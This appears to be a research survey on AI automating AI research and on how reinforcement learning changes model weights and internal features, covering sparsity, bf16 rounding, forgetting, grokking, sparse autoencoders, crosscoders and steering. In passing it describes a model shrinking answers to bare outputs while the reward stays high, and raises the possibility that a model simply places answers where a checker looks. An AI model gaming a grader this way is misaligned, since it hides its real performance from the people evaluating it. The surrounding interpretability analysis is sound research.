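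Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR writes that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

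The estimate therefore rests largely on METR's judgement. It still deserves more weight than the companies' own figures, because METR saw the evidence and published conclusions less favourable to Anthropic than the company's public statement in August.

### When acceleration sustains itself

A pace that has doubled once need not double again. Cunningham and colleagues take up the economics of this question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026). As with Good's intelligence explosion, much depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Acceleration sustains itself only while research speeds up by more than the work needed for the next improvement grows:

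time for next improvement = research needed / speed of research

If each doubling of AI capability makes research twice as fast, and the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. If research instead becomes only 1.5 times as fast and the next doubling needs twice as much of it, each doubling takes a third longer, so progress slows even though AI speeds up research more every time.

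Bottlenecks make the condition harder to meet. If AI does half of the work and goes from 10 to 20 times human speed, the whole process speeds up by only 5%. The next improvement then has to be less than 5% harder than the last one, or progress slows. If AI does 99% of the work, the same doubling speeds up the whole process by 83%. Acceleration can therefore sustain itself for long only if AI takes over more and more of the work, including choosing what to try and judging the results. Research also needs chips for experiments, and better AI doesn't immediately provide more of them.

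Claude's share of "led" work rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which suggests that the automated share is growing quickly. But a person still chooses the direction of most of that work. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR changed its view of these bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has no confidence in this conclusion. Another 12 months of progress also wouldn't show whether the condition holds, because a company can keep improving its models, even at twice the old rate, without each improvement making the next one come sooner.

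## What changes in the weights during reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning makes tiny changes to nearly all of a model's weights. Most of these changes are so small that rounding hides them, so early measurements suggested that training left most weights unchanged. Small changes can still have large effects. In one experiment, training only 13 numbers brought a model to 91% on a set of grade-school maths problems.

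### Subtracting the old weights from the new

A language model keeps most of its weights in matrices, grids of numbers that turn one vector into another. Subtracting a matrix before training from the same matrix after training gives the change:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

Training changes a weight matrix by an amount ΔW. Researchers can count the nonzero entries of ΔW, measure their sizes and compare layers. They can also calculate the rank of ΔW, the smallest number of rows from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding.

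Suppose training adds 1 to every weight in a 3 × 3 matrix. Every row of the change is (1, 1, 1), so the rest can be built from one row and the rank is 1. If training instead adds 1 only along the diagonal, the rows of the change are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). None of these can be built from the others, so the rank is 3, the highest possible, even though six of the nine weights stayed the same. A change can therefore be sparse (mostly zeros) and still have full rank.

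Low-rank adapters, or LoRA, force the change to have a low rank. The original matrix W₀ stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

output = W₀x + ABx

If A has r columns and B has r rows, the rank of AB is at most r. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-32 adapter for it has 262,144, or 1.6% as many. *Tina* (2025) trained small reasoning models using adapters with ranks from 4 to 64.

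Even full training changes each weight very little. A common learning rate is 0.000001, and the usual optimisers move a weight by roughly that much per step. A weight of 0.02 would change by about 0.005% in one step, and by about 1.5% after 300 steps in the same direction.

### The subnetwork result

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares published models before and after reinforcement learning, covering seven algorithms and several model families, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers.

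The changed weights were spread across nearly every matrix. In the four models where rank was measured, the changes averaged more than 99% of the highest possible rank. The changes remained sparse even after long training. After about 8,000 steps, 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged.

To see whether the other weights mattered, Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model normally and listed the weights that had changed. They then retrained the starting model on the same data, but let only the listed weights change. They did this for DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and for PRIME, which rewards individual steps of reasoning as well as final answers. The restricted models scored slightly higher than the normal ones. The DPO model averaged 41.9% against 40.3% across five tests, and the PRIME model scored 72.2% against 69.8% on MATH-500.

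The restricted and normal models also ended up with nearly the same weights. More than 90% agreed to within 0.00001, and all agreed to within 0.0001. The looser comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because many weights in the untrained model might also pass it. At the learning rate in these runs, a weight would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move by 0.0001.

The experiment shows that training the listed weights is enough, but not that these particular weights are necessary, since a different selection might have worked too. Training only these weights doesn't by itself save compute, because getting the list takes a full training run.

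### What rounding hides

Most of these models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight that starts on one of them has to move about 0.00006 before it rounds to the next. At 0.000001 per step, that takes about 60 steps. Near 0.6, where the gaps are larger, it takes almost 2,000 steps.

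Training software usually keeps a second copy of the weights in FP32, a 32-bit format that can record much smaller changes than bf16. The optimiser updates the FP32 copy, and the software rounds it to make the bf16 copy used to generate answers. Small changes can then add up in the FP32 copy until they are large enough to alter the bf16 copy. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that without an FP32 copy, these changes are permanently lost. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) says that training directly in bf16 needs a higher learning rate to make up for the lost updates.

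In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two copies of the weights during reinforcement learning of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that rounding hid most of the changes. In an average step, 99.5% of the FP32 weights changed, but only 0.6% of the bf16 weights did. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) had already repeated a training run in FP32. The model performed just as well, and the weight changes were no longer sparse.

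The choice of tolerance also inflated some of the original figures. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if training altered it by no more than 0.00001, which can be a substantial change for a very small weight. In one model trained with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, 80.8% of weights counted as unchanged under this rule, compared with 52.5% under a much stricter one.

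In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the unchanged weights using a test that detects any change in the stored bf16 number. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 1% to 19% for supervised fine-tuning. So the two methods do differ, but in the size of the changes they make. When the researchers raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, most of the sparsity disappeared.

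They also included ProRL, the prolonged training run that some researchers cite as evidence of new abilities. It visibly changed 62% to 64% of the weights, depending on the version, compared with 46% to 55% in three other models trained from the same starting point. Longer training therefore moves a model further from its original weights, but these figures don't show whether the extra changes added abilities.

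Weight changes that are lost in rounding can matter a lot. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, trained a small Qwen model on puzzles about who is lying. The FP32 version's accuracy on 64 puzzles rose from 17% to 84% after one step, while the rounded version was still at 19% after three. One step can hardly have taught the model logic, so it probably drew out an ability the model already had.

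In ordinary training, the model that writes the answers can be 50 to 150 steps behind the weights that the optimiser is adjusting. To reduce this lag, Gao and Gao propose rounding the weights randomly. A weight that lies 30% of the way from one bf16 number to the next is rounded up 30% of the time, so small changes show up immediately on average. They also calculate the training loss on the same rounded copy that wrote the answers. Over 25 paired runs, this improved accuracy by an average of 6.1 points.

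This seems to conflict with the FP32 run by Shenfeld and colleagues, which brought no improvement. But their learning rates were at least ten times as high, so rounding would have delayed learning much less. Gao and Gao's evidence comes from a recent preprint. Their 25 paired runs used models with at most 4 billion parameters, and they ran many of their other comparisons only once.

### Which directions change

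Zhu and colleagues think that reinforcement learning avoids the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly, and that rounding makes this pattern look like sparsity.

A change to a matrix can leave its main behaviour almost intact and still alter what it does to some inputs. For example, the matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 1) multiplies the first entry of a vector by 10 and leaves the second alone, so its principal direction is (1, 0). Replacing both zeros with 0.5 turns that direction by only 3.2 degrees and raises its strength from 10 to 10.03. But the new matrix turns the vector (0, 1) into (0.5, 1), while the original left it unchanged.

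Zhu and colleagues measured these angles and strengths in models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning barely turned the principal directions or changed their strengths, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. In their explanation, reinforcement learning limits how far the model's output probabilities can move in one step, which keeps the weight changes small. The structure of the pretrained model then steers those changes away from its principal directions, and rounding hides the smallest ones.

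They also tested which weights training needs to change. They call a weight principal if it is among the largest in a simplified, low-rank version of its matrix. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, allowing only some weights to change, and averaged the scores on four maths tests.

| Weights allowed to change | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
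| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| All but the principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small weights only | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Small or not principal | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random selection | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training only the principal weights gave the worst result, as the theory predicts. But the differences are modest, and training the non-principal half did no better than training a larger random selection. Many different sets of weights seem able to produce much of the improvement, so the subnetwork that Mukherjee and colleagues found looks less special.

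The theory also led Zhu and colleagues to doubt PiSSA, a kind of LoRA that starts from a matrix's principal directions. In runs of 200 steps, PiSSA did no better than ordinary LoRA, and at higher learning rates its training often collapsed earlier.

The evidence for steering is weaker than the evidence for small changes, because any small enough change leaves strong directions nearly intact, whatever process made it. In the example, adding 5 instead of 0.5 would have turned the principal direction by 24 degrees. A fair test would compare reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning after both have changed the weights by the same total amount.

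Rounding could explain some of the other findings. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same base with different data and algorithms. In one typical layer, the weights that changed in both of two runs made up about 58% of those that changed in either, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. Rounding could account for some of this overlap, because small weights cross rounding boundaries more easily and all five runs started with the same small weights. Principal weights tend to be large, so rounding would hide changes to them and slow down a run that trains only those weights.

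To show that the model's structure is responsible, Zhu and colleagues rotated some matrices in ways that left the model's outputs the same. The locations of the changes then no longer matched those in the original model. This suggests that structure matters, but a rotation also changes which individual weights are small, so the result doesn't rule out rounding as the cause.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

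Training a model on one task often makes it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities because it changes fewer weights. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea against several others and found that forgetting depends instead on how far the model's answers move from its original ones.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and software tool use, and a separate model on a robot task. Reinforcement learning rewarded only success. For supervised fine-tuning on maths and science, the example answers came from stronger models. The researchers trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning to the same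 level on the new skill weakened old abilities, most of all in maths.

Their measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the base model, π₀, and the trained one, π:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = sum over answers y of π₀(y) × log(π₀(y) / π(y))

They average this over prompts from the new task. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, and the base model gives the first 60% of the time, the second 20% and a wrong answer 20%. One trained model gives the first answer 74% of the time, the second 25% and a wrong answer 1%. Another gives the first 1% of the time, the second 98% and a wrong answer 1%. Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence is 0.43 for the one that kept the base model's preference and 2.74 for the one that reversed it.

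This distance predicted forgetting well. In a small image-recognition network that Shenfeld and colleagues could train hundreds of times, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the weights changed. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

An experiment on the small network supports the link. The researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the base model's own preferences and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. The protection against forgetting therefore comes from staying close to the old answers, which supervised fine-tuning can also do with suitable examples.

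Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point because it can only reinforce answers the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case with right-or-wrong rewards, training ends at the always-correct model nearest to the starting one. Real neural networks don't generally meet the proof's conditions. The proof also uses the KL divergence with the two models swapped, though that version predicted forgetting almost as well as the original, at 93%.

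### Own answers, outside rewards

In all these results, the model trains on text it wrote itself. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a maths model on its own correct answers, as STaR does, 91% of the weights stayed the same. DPO, which they count as reinforcement learning, left less than 8% unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting also depended on whether the model trained on its own text. Training on the model's own correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO.

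The rewards in these experiments came from outside the model. Zhu and colleagues checked final answers against known solutions, and Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded success on the task. Neither team used votes or confidence as the reward in its own training runs. A model trained on votes also learns from its own text, so we might expect small changes there too, at least early on.

A collapsed voting run would be a hard test of whether forgetting increases with KL divergence from the base model. A model that writes random tokens is very far from its base model, so it should forget a lot. The collapsed models in *Co-rewarding* forgot little, which is consistent with the link only if their answers stayed much closer to the base model's than random tokens would be.

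### Thirteen trained numbers

If reinforcement learning needs only a small change, a very small adapter should be able to hold it. A 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that LoRA can match full reinforcement learning even at rank 1. But a rank-1 adapter still needs a column and a row of numbers for each matrix, which adds up to thousands.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained far fewer parameters using TinyLoRA, a method that can shrink an adapter to a single trained number. With 13 trained parameters, a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion parameters reached 91% on GSM8K. On harder tests such as AIME and MATH-500, the method kept 90% of the improvement while training a thousandth as many parameters. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to perform equally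 well.

Thirteen bf16 numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much as 26 letters of plain text. That is too little to hold instructions for solving word problems, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed. This is strong evidence for elicitation on GSM8K. It is weaker evidence about training in general, because GSM8K is easy for current models and Qwen models can improve even with random rewards. The 91% is also the model's final score, not its improvement from training.

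Ordinary training produces changes of nearly full rank even though 13 numbers are enough for the improvement. This is possible because rank counts every independent pattern in a change, however faint, including any the improvement didn't require. Rounding can also raise the rank. Suppose the FP32 change to a 3 × 3 matrix is the same small amount in every entry, so the change has rank 1. If only the diagonal weights are small enough for the change to register after rounding, the stored change has rank 3.

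None of these measurements shows what the model learned. Adding all of ΔW to the base model reproduces the trained model, but only because ΔW is defined as the difference between the two. Knowing which weights changed doesn't help much either, because a single weight takes part in many computations. Even from TinyLoRA's 13 numbers, researchers can't tell whether the model now checks its work, reasons for longer or just puts its answer where the checker looks for it. To find out, they have to examine the hidden states that the changed weights produce.

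## What changes in the model's internal representations?

In the language models researchers have examined, training mostly changes how strongly and when a model uses features it already had. Short reinforcement learning runs on maths mainly strengthened features for layout and answer formatting. Other experiments suggest that a model also learns when to take reasoning steps it could already carry out. These findings cover only part of what the hidden states contain. Researchers have fully explained a learned skill only in tiny networks trained on one narrow task.

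### A network that adds by going round a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add on a clock with 113 hours. The network practised on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but still did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the practice sums, its accuracy on the rest jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump grokking.

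The team took the trained network apart by hand to see how it did the sums. It turned each number into an angle on a circle, and adding two numbers then meant adding their angles. The network did this with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

It scored each possible answer c to the sum a + b roughly as follows:

score(c) = sum over frequencies k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

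A frequency is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. With a frequency of 1 alone, an answer off by one would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the right answer's 1. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five cosines have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

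Removing these five frequencies left the network no better than guessing. The other frequencies made its answers worse, and removing all of them cut the loss on those answers by 70%.

### Learning that the test score did not show

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they measured the network's loss when they kept only the five frequencies. They also measured its loss on the practice sums when they removed those frequencies, which shows how much the network had come to depend on them.

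For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the practice sums without using the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000, removing those frequencies hurt its performance more and more, and it got better at working with them alone. Its ordinary losses on the practice sums and on sums it hadn't seen stayed flat during this period. Accuracy jumped only in the last phase, between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when the network lost what it had memorised.

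Weight decay, a rule that shrinks all the weights a little at each step, seems to drive this process. The circular method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so the shrinking favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never switched from memorising to the circular method.

This explanation meets the three tests of a causal explanation about as well as any explanation of a network trained from scratch can. The two measurements track the change from its beginning, keeping only the five frequencies preserves the skill, and removing them destroys it.

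It leaves open why training finds circular features at all. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes a "lottery ticket" mechanism for two-layer networks, in which some parts of the network come to dominate because their random starting weights happened to be favourable. The paper uses this mechanism to explain the whole course of grokking, from memorising to the late jump.

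### Why this has not carried over to large models

Nanda and colleagues give several reasons why their method doesn't scale. The analysis took a lot of manual work, and both measurements apply only to small networks doing this one task. Their network solved the task with a single circuit, a set of weights that together carry out one computation. Large language models use many larger circuits to solve much harder problems. The team also couldn't predict from the measurements when the jump would come, and computing the measurements requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use.

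Modular addition was also easier to analyze because it has a neat mathematical solution to look for, unlike writing a good essay or fixing a bug. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that the Fourier analysis behind this result, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, is specific to modular addition. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), exact analysis is hard even for other kinds of modular arithmetic, because some of them have no such formula.

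Networks can also learn different solutions to the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for what these solutions have in common, but describes earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn different circuits. If that also happens in language models, a circuit that took months to work out in one model might not exist in the next.

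In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it may widen as models grow. For language models, researchers have mostly settled for the smaller question of which features changed in training and whether those changes affect the score.

### One dictionary for thirteen checkpoints

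Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to list the features active in one checkpoint, but comparing two checkpoints is harder. Each SAE numbers its features arbitrarily, so if researchers train a separate SAE on each checkpoint, feature 500 in one SAE has no particular relation to feature 500 in the other.

Fixed-SAE Track, which Du and colleagues introduced in September 2026, avoids this by using the same SAE for every checkpoint. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths for 600 steps and kept 13 checkpoints, including the starting model. They then trained one SAE on hidden states pooled from all 13. It had 12,288 features, with exactly 32 active at a time. They froze the SAE after training, so each feature corresponded to the same direction in every checkpoint.

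The drift of a feature is the change in its average strength over all the examples:

drift = average strength at the last checkpoint − average strength in the base model

About ten features accounted for most of the change. The ones that grew stronger were active on arithmetic signs such as + and ×, paragraph breaks, the starts of new steps and the edges of typeset formulas. One arithmetic-sign feature had a drift of +0.47 in one run. The features that weakened were active on the objects and units in the problem, or on connecting words. In a related maths model, training also weakened features for garbled characters and runaway blank lines, so part of what it did was stop answers from degenerating.

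The overall change was small. At the end of training, the model's active features still overlapped by 72% with the base model's. Four reinforcement learning algorithms changed loosely similar features, with an average correlation of 0.42 between runs. The features they weakened were more alike across algorithms than the features they strengthened.

Du and colleagues also searched for features whose strength rose along with the training reward, and again found mostly line breaks and step markers. This result adds little, because any feature that grows steadily over 13 checkpoints will correlate with a reward that also grows steadily.

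### What steering reproduces

To test whether the strengthened features matter, Du and colleagues steered the base model along them at layer 27, one of its last. The table shows the results at increasing steering strengths. As before, strict accuracy requires the trained answer markers and lenient accuracy ignores them.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with the markers |
|---|---|---|---|
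| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base, steered, dose 5 | 7.5% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| Base, steered, dose 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Base, steered, dose 15 | 11.7% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Base, steered, dose 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

At a dose of 10, the steered model did about as well as the trained one. The confidence intervals imply a test of about 120 problems, so the steered model's lead in strict accuracy is two problems. Steering in random directions produced no similar peak in performance. At a dose of 20, the model could barely answer.

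Formatting explains nearly all of this gain. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the share of answers with the markers. If steering had changed only the markers, strict accuracy would have reached about 27.5% × 60% = 16.5%. Lenient accuracy rose by seven problems out of 120, which could be chance.

According to the paper's summary, steering recovers "around 80%" of the performance gain from reinforcement learning, but none of the reported results gives that figure. Steering added 14.2 points of strict accuracy and training added 12.5, so steering recovered more than the full gain. The claim makes sense only for strict accuracy, where most of the gain is formatting, so it doesn't mean that steering recovers 80% of an improvement in reasoning.

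These formatting features pass the first test of a causal explanation, since their strength changed with training. They mostly pass the second, since adding them to the base model reproduces the gain. But Du and colleagues chose how much to add by trying several amounts, while a strict test would add the amount that training produced. They did not run the third test, which is to remove the same features from the trained model and see whether the gain disappears.

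### Features that arithmetic depends on

They did remove a different group of features that they suspected did arithmetic. They looked for features that met four conditions, including being active in the base model's rare correct answers and growing stronger across several maths benchmarks.

Removing this group lowered the trained model's lenient accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Removing a group of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point, and removing random groups of the same size had almost no effect. In one example without the original group, the model still wrote an orderly solution but got the numbers wrong along the way. Performance on general-knowledge questions and logic puzzles hardly changed. In other tests in the paper, removing the same group lowered GSM8K accuracy by 30 to 37 points, possibly because the team scored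 those tests differently.

The features are clearly important for arithmetic, but they may not be the cause of the gain from training. Du and colleagues report removing them only from trained models. If the base model relies on them just as much, removing them would lower its score too, and the gain would need another explanation.

Adding the arithmetic features to the base model also helped little, raising accuracy by at most 6 points, compared with about 34 from training. The trained model keeps these features active throughout its answer, while in the base model they fade. Du and colleagues infer that arithmetic depends on a state the model has to keep renewing as it writes, which a fixed addition can't supply. This is plausible, but these features may also be only a small part of what changed. The paper identifies one group of features that can produce a gain, mostly in formatting, and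 another that the trained model needs for arithmetic, but no group that does both.

A simpler experiment in the appendix tells us as much about elicitation as the steering does. The team put a few worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base, with worked examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 61.4% |
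| After reinforcement learning, with worked examples | 73.2% | 45.0% |

On GSM8K, the examples produced almost as much gain as training did, but on the harder MATH-500 problems they produced only about a third as much. The rest of the gain may reflect ability the model already had but these examples failed to draw out, or something it learned during training. The examples also shifted the model's features in partly the same way as training did, with a correlation of 0.46.

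### Changes that the reward does not show

In the modular addition network, the losses stayed flat while the algorithm formed. Reinforcement learning can also change a model in ways that the usual curves don't show.

In Fixed-SAE Track, about 86% of the total strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, mostly in formatting features. Features related to the content of the reasoning changed later. Du and colleagues describe the overall change as gradual, but they saved a checkpoint only every 50 steps, so their data would look the same if most of the change had happened suddenly at step 20.

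Another run seemed to collapse. The average length of the model's answers to its training problems dropped from 205 tokens to 9, because the model had learned to write only an answer between the markers. The reward stayed high, so it didn't reveal this change. The model still wrote normal solutions to problems from other collections, and the arithmetic features stayed stable, so the damage was smaller than the answers to training problems suggested.

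A plateau can also be misleading. The original run stopped improving because its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was scheduled to shrink towards zero. The 2,000-step run continued from that point with a constant learning rate and raised lenient accuracy by about 11 points. Du and colleagues don't use steering or ablation to trace that improvement to particular features, so its cause inside the model is unknown. Their feature-by-feature account covers the short run, in which the model mostly learned to format its answers.

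### Crosscoders and features that only look new

If training gives a model a new ability, it might also create a new feature. Researchers can search for such features with crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024. Like an SAE, a crosscoder breaks hidden states into a few active features, but it reads the states of two models at once. It gives each feature a single strength and two directions, one for rebuilding each model's state. If a feature's direction for the base model shrinks to zero length, the feature doesn't help rebuild that model's states, so training appears to have created it.

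The usual score for this compares the lengths of the two directions:

score = ½ × (1 + (trained length − base length) / the longer of the two)

A score of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a score near 1 means it appears only in the trained model.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that many features with a score near 1 aren't new. They compared a small Google base model, Gemma 2 2B, with the version that Google had trained to chat. An ordinary crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them were also in the base model.

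There are two ways for this to happen. A crosscoder's training penalises the lengths of both directions, to keep the number of active features low. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the chat model's hidden state and 0.3 to the base model's, and the penalty is 0.6 per unit of length. For the base model, the crosscoder looks for the length b that minimises

(0.3 − b)² + 0.6 × b

The best length for the base model is b = 0. Leaving the feature out adds 0.09 to the rebuilding error, but any length above zero adds more to the penalty than it reduces the error. For the chat model, the best length is 0.7. The score is therefore 1, as if the feature were new, although the true contributions would give 0.85. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

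The crosscoder can also split one feature into two. If both models use the same direction with a length of 1, a single shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, also add 2, so the penalty does not push the crosscoder to merge them. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly separate features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

The first of their two remedies, Latent Scaling, takes a feature that seems new and calculates how much of it would best help reconstruct the base model's states. If that amount is close to the amount for the chat model, the feature existed before training. The second is to train the crosscoder with no penalty on length and a fixed limit on how many features can be active. Splitting a feature in two then uses two of the available places, which favors keeping one shared feature. Most of the features that this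 version assigned only to the chat model passed the Latent Scaling check. They include features for questions about the model's own experiences, false claims by the user and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

To test whether these features matter, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's hidden states and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They compared the resulting next-token predictions with the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens they measured, the half of the features most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%.

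This is a partial version of the second test, because the later layers still belonged to the chat model and the outcome was a match in predictions rather than a better score. The researchers didn't remove the features from the chat model in these experiments, so they didn't run the third test. They also can't distinguish a feature that training created from an old one that now appears in different places. Finding a "new" feature with a crosscoder therefore supports the claim that the two models differ there, but not that training created the feature.

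The study is mainly about chat training, but Minder and colleagues also saw the same false "new" features in models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge, so the error isn't limited to chat models.

### Steering a base model through a solution

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) propose that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform. To test this, they kept the base model's weights fixed and used a trained reasoning model to select the kind of step the base model would take next.

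They first collected reasoning models' solutions and trained a very small SAE on the hidden states for whole sentences. The SAE had between 5 and 50 features in the first version of the paper, so each feature had to represent a broad kind of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind of step, they then found a direction that made the base model more likely to continue as the reasoning model had.

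The base model then wrote a solution while the reasoning model processed the same text. At selected points where the two models' predictions differed, the SAE identified the kind of step the reasoning model would take, and the method added the matching direction to the base model's hidden state. A small extra network set the strength of this addition.

The 2026 revision tests this on models trained in different ways. The table shows three reasoning models built from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which scored about 70% on GSM8K and 61% on MATH-500 without steering.

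| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K, steered base | GSM8K, reasoning model | MATH-500, steered base | MATH-500, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 95.5% | 97.2% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 78.4% | 97.6% | 66.4% | 97.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 97.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% |

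Steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model across four models trained only by reinforcement learning, but about 8% across the four that imitated DeepSeek-R1. This fits the results from giving models many attempts at each problem, where imitating a stronger model could add abilities but reinforcement learning mostly didn't.

The controls are good. On two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing the kind of step at random cut this to 20–28%. Steering with random directions of the same size made the base model do worse than no steering. The method steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens for these four models.

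Still, the steered system includes the trained model, which processes every word and selects what to do next. Its selections could in principle encode an answer, since 30 choices among 15 kinds of step can carry more than 100 bits of information and a whole number below 1,000 needs only 10. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few interventions can't spell out an answer, and the method isn't designed to pass answers on. But selecting the next step is a large part of solving a problem, and the base model didn't do that here. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the base model can carry out the steps than that it could have found the solution.

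The base model's starting score also differs between versions of the paper. Without steering, the same model scored 92.6% on GSM8K in the first version and about 70% in the revised one. The evaluation must have changed, and the size of the gap depends on it. If the base model can reach 92.6% under other conditions, much of the rise from 70% to 95.5% may come from fixing poor answers that a better prompt or a more lenient grader would also have fixed. The conclusion about imitation changed too. In the first version, steering recovered 82% of R1-Distill-32B's gap on GSM8K, and the researchers took such results as support for their general claim. In the revised version, steering recovers only 32%, and they conclude that imitation does teach new steps.

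The study's causal evidence is strongest on the second test, because adding the steps to the base model produces most of the gain. It is weaker on the first, because Venhoff and colleagues reproduce most of the trained model's advantage by steering the base model but don't show that training changed the model in the same way. They don't run the third test, since they remove parts only from their own steering system and not from the trained model. The low recovery for models trained by imitation might mean that those models learned new steps or, as they acknowledge, that their method found poor directions for them. All four models trained only by reinforcement learning come from the Qwen2.5 family, which can improve even with random rewards.

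### What these comparisons can miss

In Fixed-SAE Track, the hidden states rebuilt from the features leave about 52% of the variation in the real ones unexplained. The interventions are still valid, because steering and ablation change only the chosen features and leave the unexplained part in place. But if the main effect of training lies in that part, the method can't find it. This is a real possibility, since Minder and colleagues found that, over full responses, the part their crosscoder failed to rebuild carried at least as much of the difference between the two models as the part it rebuilt.

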